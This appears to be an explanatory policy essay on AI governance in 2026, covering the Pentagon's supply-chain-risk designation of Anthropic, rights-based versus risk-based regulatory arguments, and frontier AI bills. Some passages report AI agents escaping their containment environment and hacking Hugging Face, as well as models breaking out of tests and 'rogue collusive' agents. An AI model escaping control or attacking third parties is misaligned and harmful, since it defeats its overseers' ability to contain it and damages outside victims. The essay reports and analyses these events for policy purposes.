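Commercial pressure seems to have decided how quickly the models came back, but not the terms. Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use, came back four days before Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public. The company also had to change its safeguards and accept more government testing. If commercial pressure had decided the terms, we would expect officials to have freed the most profitable product first and asked for little in return. On the day of the partial exemption, another developer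 released its new models only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Officials were apparently still willing to delay sales when they had security concerns.

The technical fix does not fully explain the withdrawal either. Anthropic says government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that good, the new classifier may have mattered partly because it gave officials a reason to back down. Bove (2026) quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying the government had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, but an official who had yielded to business pressure would probably say something similar.

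The lawsuit might have hurried the government too, since Commerce's legal theory was new and a judge might have rejected it. But the first concession came only three days after Legion sued, when negotiations had already been going on for almost two weeks. Commercial cost probably explains why officials hurried, and their security concerns explain what they asked for, but only internal records could show which mattered more.

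### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation

The Pentagon dispute had begun months earlier over what the military could do with Claude. Defense agencies had used it since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to direct weapons by itself and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

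The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which excluded it from sensitive military systems. He used two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

The government argued that it could not trust Anthropic as a supplier. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with the company, warned in a four-page memo that it might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* quotes a government lawyer who feared that Anthropic would "manipulate the software" if it disliked what the military was doing. The government later conceded that Anthropic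 could not alter a model already running on military systems, and argued instead that it might hide something in the next version. This worry is partly reasonable even without evidence of a plot, because testers cannot find every flaw in a model and Anthropic had objected to some military uses.

### The retaliation claim

Anthropic's main constitutional claim was that officials had punished it for speaking. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists what Anthropic had to prove: that its speech was protected, that the punishment was severe enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway.

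Lin found most of the evidence in the officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the president had called it "radical left". Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

The government replied that it would have acted even if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. Its best evidence was the ultimatum, since Hegseth had threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted the terms, not unless it stopped speaking publicly. Lin answered that the Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for two years, and that nobody had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened to force the company to supply Claude as essential to national security, which made little sense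 if he feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

The breadth of the measures also hurt the government's case. Courts give officials more freedom when they act as customers than when they regulate the public, but a customer cannot normally forbid other companies to deal with a supplier it dislikes. Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to answer the accusations first, and that its conduct did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Congress passed that law in 2010 out of concern about foreign suppliers, and it covers adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

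| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the other law, passed in 2018 |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and made the block permanent |
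| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1 |

Neither of Lin's rulings required the Pentagon to buy Claude. She left it free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

The speech claim lost in Washington in April, when the judges found that Anthropic had not shown that the designation was chilling its speech during the lawsuit, MeriTalk reports. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a conflict. When the same three judges heard the full case in May, two of them suggested that the model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its supplier were reason enough for the designation. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can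 Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a security risk covered by the 2018 law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the majority also found no constitutional violation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

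Two differences probably explain most of the split. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, whereas Lin was also reviewing orders covering every federal agency and contractors' private business. The majority accepted distrust of an opaque product as a security reason, while Lin wanted some evidence that Anthropic would interfere with it. She reasoned that otherwise the government could turn almost any critic into a security risk by saying it no longer trusted them.

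On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The petition was still pending in late November. At that time, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

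### Why one dispute went to court and the other to negotiation

Lin granted the preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the negotiations over the June letter took 18 days, so speed does not explain the difference.

The evidence of motive explains more. In its case against the Pentagon, Anthropic could point to Amodei's public statements and to what officials had said about them, so Lin did not need to decide whether an AI model is speech. *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), from free speech groups including EFF, had argued that Anthropic's choices about Claude's design are also protected expression, but she did not rule on that theory. A direct speech challenge to the June letter would almost certainly have raised the question of whether a model is speech, because the letter restricted the models themselves.

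Anthropic could have claimed that the June letter was retaliation too. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order. But Commerce could point to Amazon's report as a reason unrelated to Anthropic's opinions, and Hegseth did not run the department that sent the letter.

Anthropic also had more reason to negotiate in June. It could train a better classifier without giving up any principle, and it had already said that the government should have the power to stop unsafe releases. In the Pentagon dispute, it would have had to accept two uses of Claude that it considered wrong or unsafe. Even so, Michael thought a contract was within reach on 4 March, but by then the president and Hegseth had publicly announced the punishment, and Hegseth had called his decision final.

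## Do advocates of stricter AI rules argue from rights or from risk, and with what result?

Advocates of stricter AI rules use both kinds of argument, but the main bills in Congress rest almost entirely on risk. Rights arguments are more prominent in public statements and in European law. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a safety law for frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Legislators were taking the idea of such a law more seriously than they had a year earlier, probably more because of an attack by OpenAI's agents in July than because of any change in how advocates argued.

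### Consent to being put at risk

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists two conditions for lifting the ban: scientists must broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed safely and kept under control, and the public must strongly support developing it. The signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

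The demand for scientific consensus is a consequence argument, because good enough evidence of safety would satisfy it. The demand for public support is closer to a rights argument, because the ban would stay if the public refused superintelligence, even if every expert agreed it was safe. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK".

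The idea behind this complaint is that people wrong a stranger by exposing them to a serious danger without permission, even if nothing goes wrong. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the other people on the road. But sober drivers also put strangers at some risk, and few people think they need each stranger's permission. If everyone could veto every risk, planes could not fly over houses. Advocates therefore have to say either that only risks above some level need consent, or that a community can consent on behalf of its members.

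The signers ask for the community's consent, not each individual's. This makes the demand workable, but a majority's approval is not the consent of the people it outvoted, so the condition protects democratic control better than it protects any individual's right. A risk threshold would protect individuals, but the argument would then depend on how dangerous superintelligence is, and advocates would be arguing from risk again.

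Like the opponents of software patents, the signers supported one text for different reasons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said that the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense and simply required adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous.

The institute published a poll at the same time, in which 64 per cent of Americans said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited this as showing that 95 per cent don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not show that, because someone can want regulation and still want the United States to get there first. It better supports the narrower point that the public has not agreed to what the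 companies are doing.

### Human control as a principle

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should adopt the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The word "always" makes this sound like one of Nozick's side constraints, since it allows no exception for a system that would do better unsupervised. Burnham also said that elected governments must shape AI's future, which is a claim about who is entitled to decide. Proof that the companies were deciding well would not refute it.

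Burnham gave the committee mostly risk-based reasons. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he read from a letter that the government's AI Security Institute had just sent him. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham added that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

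He proposed four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check the developers' work, and the technology serves good purposes. He hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. So far the principle has led to a new cabinet committee and a request that companies be transparent, but no binding rule.

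The principle is easier to defend as a right when the subject is weapons. In June Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, which the Miami Herald's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* describes as an attempt to limit the military's use of AI in lethal strikes. Someone who thinks no machine should decide to kill a person would support such a limit even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Anthropic, by contrast, objected to autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough.

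### Children and workers

Politicians often talk about protecting children from AI but seldom mention children's rights. Schiff and Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, proposed the SAFE KIDS Act to regulate chatbots. In his office's announcement, *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*, Curtis mentions harmful content, emotional dependence and misuse of personal information. These are all harms, so a chatbot that caused none of them would presumably satisfy him.

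A rights argument could start from the fact that young children cannot meaningfully consent to a company studying and influencing them. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child supports such an argument, and in 2021 its monitoring committee applied the convention to the online world. But the United States has never ratified the convention, so American campaigners can make little use of it in court.

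Workers' rights are even less visible in the American debate. Gizmodo quotes a supporter of a June draft of federal AI legislation who said it "protects workers", but the remark does not mention any right. European law is more specific about workers' rights.

### How the EU joined risk to rights

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by risk, which it defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It bans some practices, including social scoring and most systems that infer the emotions of workers or pupils. Systems for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing count as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

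The Act also requires public bodies and some private companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. For example, a city council that wants software to recommend which housing benefit claims to approve must describe how it will use the software, who might be harmed and how, how staff will supervise the software, and what the council will do if something goes wrong. It then sends the results to a regulator. This duty does not itself require the council to drop the software if the council expects some families to lose benefits wrongly, although those families may have claims under other laws.

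Critics think the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act treats rights as one more risk to manage. In 2021 Fanny Hidvégi, Daniel Leufer and Estelle Massé, of the campaign group Access Now, argued that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights instead of risks. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argue that the Act borrows its methods from product safety law, which suits toys and machinery better than fundamental rights. Engineers can test how often a brake fails, but discrimination has no agreed failure rate to test against.

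Defenders reply that European courts already weigh most rights against other interests by asking whether a restriction is proportionate. Alessandro Mantelero, an Italian law professor, has developed a structured method for assessing effects on rights. Assessing software before it is used can also help people who would never learn that it had treated them unfairly and so would never sue.

The Act's timetable gives the critics some support. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The EU changed the timetable in 2026. Postponing those duties also postpones the rights assessment, because it applies only to high-risk systems. The bans did not depend on the standards and had applied since February 2025. A rights protection written as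 a prohibition was therefore safer from delay than one attached to a risk category.

### Risk arguments from inside the companies

The best-known American argument for slowing AI came from employees of leading AI companies, who asked Washington in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a race in which every company might benefit from a slower pace, but any company would be at a disadvantage if it slowed down alone.

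The letter makes a consequence argument, and an opponent could answer it by showing that the risks are small or that a slowdown would let a less careful country take the lead. The Office of Congressman Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill to track how far AI systems can develop their successors, as a direct response to the letter.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had made more detailed proposals a month earlier. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

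In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

*Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports critics' complaint that the bill's threshold would let technology companies decide on acceptable body counts and put a price on human life. Many people share that intuition, but any law that lets officials stop a product has to specify how much danger justifies doing so. A company whose model killed ten people could still be sued or prosecuted. The objection would be much stronger if the bill took away powers that officials already have. Hashim's *Anthropic's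 weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) argues that it might, by making it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's own models in June without having to meet any such threshold.

### Three bills and their sponsors' reasons

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three substantial bills on frontier models that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

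| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Distinctive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organizations | Licence required before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

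The SAFE AI Act's sponsors gave their reasons for the bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" and that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of tests and hacked other companies. Maloy wanted developers to show, before wide release, that they had done the necessary work. Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. None of the three claimed that the public has a right to refuse the technology.

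Schiff had given his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), pointing to developers who "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents" and to Congress's failure to regulate social media. When Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, he promised protection from catastrophic risk, clear rules for developers and continued American leadership, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He is not formally a sponsor of the revised version.

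Two parts of the SAFE AI draft come close to the rights arguments, although the sponsors defend the bill by pointing to its effects. The regulator could require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues read this as including the power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. People who never agreed to bear the risk could then be compensated, but they could not veto it. Most of the draft's measures would not apply for 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

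California, New York and Illinois have moved faster, enacting rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Did the July attack matter more than the arguments?

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development. Advocates of stricter rules had warned for years that AI systems might escape control, and they now had an example.

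The clearest sign of the risk argument's political effect is a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the bill on 23 July. Four months later, Jacobs referred to models that hack other companies when she explained the SAFE AI Act, whose liability rule would cover very similar conduct.

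Several proposals came before the attack, so it cannot explain everything. California passed its law in 2025. On 4 June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, and Amodei's proposals that month included loss of control. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Trahan decided to support a bill because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was also an event, but it concerned what a model could do for a human attacker.

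The attack did not immediately change what negotiators wanted either. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that senators still planned in September to override state laws. The main bills had dropped the idea by December. By then the companies' own calls for a slowdown and the November elections, which gave Democrats control of Congress, had also changed the politics, and the public record does not show how much each mattered.

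The arguments had hardly changed, but the attack gave more legislators a reason to believe them. What Schiff and Jacobs said about losing control would have been familiar to the people who signed the statement of October 2025. Similarly, in the campaign against the death penalty, the claim that courts convict innocent people became much more persuasive once DNA tests had proved it in particular cases.

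### The lawsuits of November 2026

Advocates of restriction have a weaker position in American courts than their opponents. Someone who wants to publish a model can at least argue that the First Amendment protects it. But the Constitution restrains governments, and in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) the Supreme Court held that it does not generally oblige a state to protect people from private violence. People who object to the risks OpenAI imposes on them therefore have to rely on another kind of law.

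Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Their aim is close to that of the superintelligence statement, but their legal claim is about how companies do business.

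Private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law have to show that they lost money or property. The state's supreme court made this easier for campaign groups in 2023 by ruling that an organization can count staff time it diverted to deal with the practice it is challenging. Even so, the non-profits are asking a judge to halt an industry mainly because of harm that has not happened.

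California's attorney general does not have to show such a loss. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The case concerns one defendant and a past attack on an identifiable victim, so a judge can decide it without ruling on whether frontier AI should exist. Both lawsuits were weeks old in early December, but the state's looks more likely to succeed.

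### What opponents reply

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. He meant that large companies want rules only they can afford to follow. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to avoid this by covering only the few companies that spend the most on AI research. A start-up would not have to pay for audits until it had grown very large.

Companies can also capture a regulator by getting weak rules, and Hashim suspects that Anthropic is seeking them with its draft. Sacks's accusation implies that companies will support rules that burden their rivals more than themselves, while Hashim's implies that they will support limits on what the government can do to them. Both could be true of different proposals from the same company, so its support for "regulation" in general is poor evidence of its motives, and the details of each bill matter more.

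Defenders of open models object that licensing would end them. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, and because nobody can recall published weights, a cautious official would refuse open models more often than equally capable closed ones. Developers who modify a licensed model might also need new approval each time, and volunteers, unlike companies, could not afford this.

This objection is persuasive for the most capable models but much less so for the smaller ones that most people download. Legislators could exempt any model that tests below a set level of danger, which would protect most open development. They would still take the strongest private models away from users such as Gladstein's dissident, who could object that this violates their rights as well as harms them.

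Licensing also gives officials power over companies that criticize them. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public statements, and a licensing office could do the same less openly by delaying an approval. The Senate negotiators' answer in September was to let a company challenge a refusal in federal court. That would help, but a company with a new model to sell might prefer to keep quiet.
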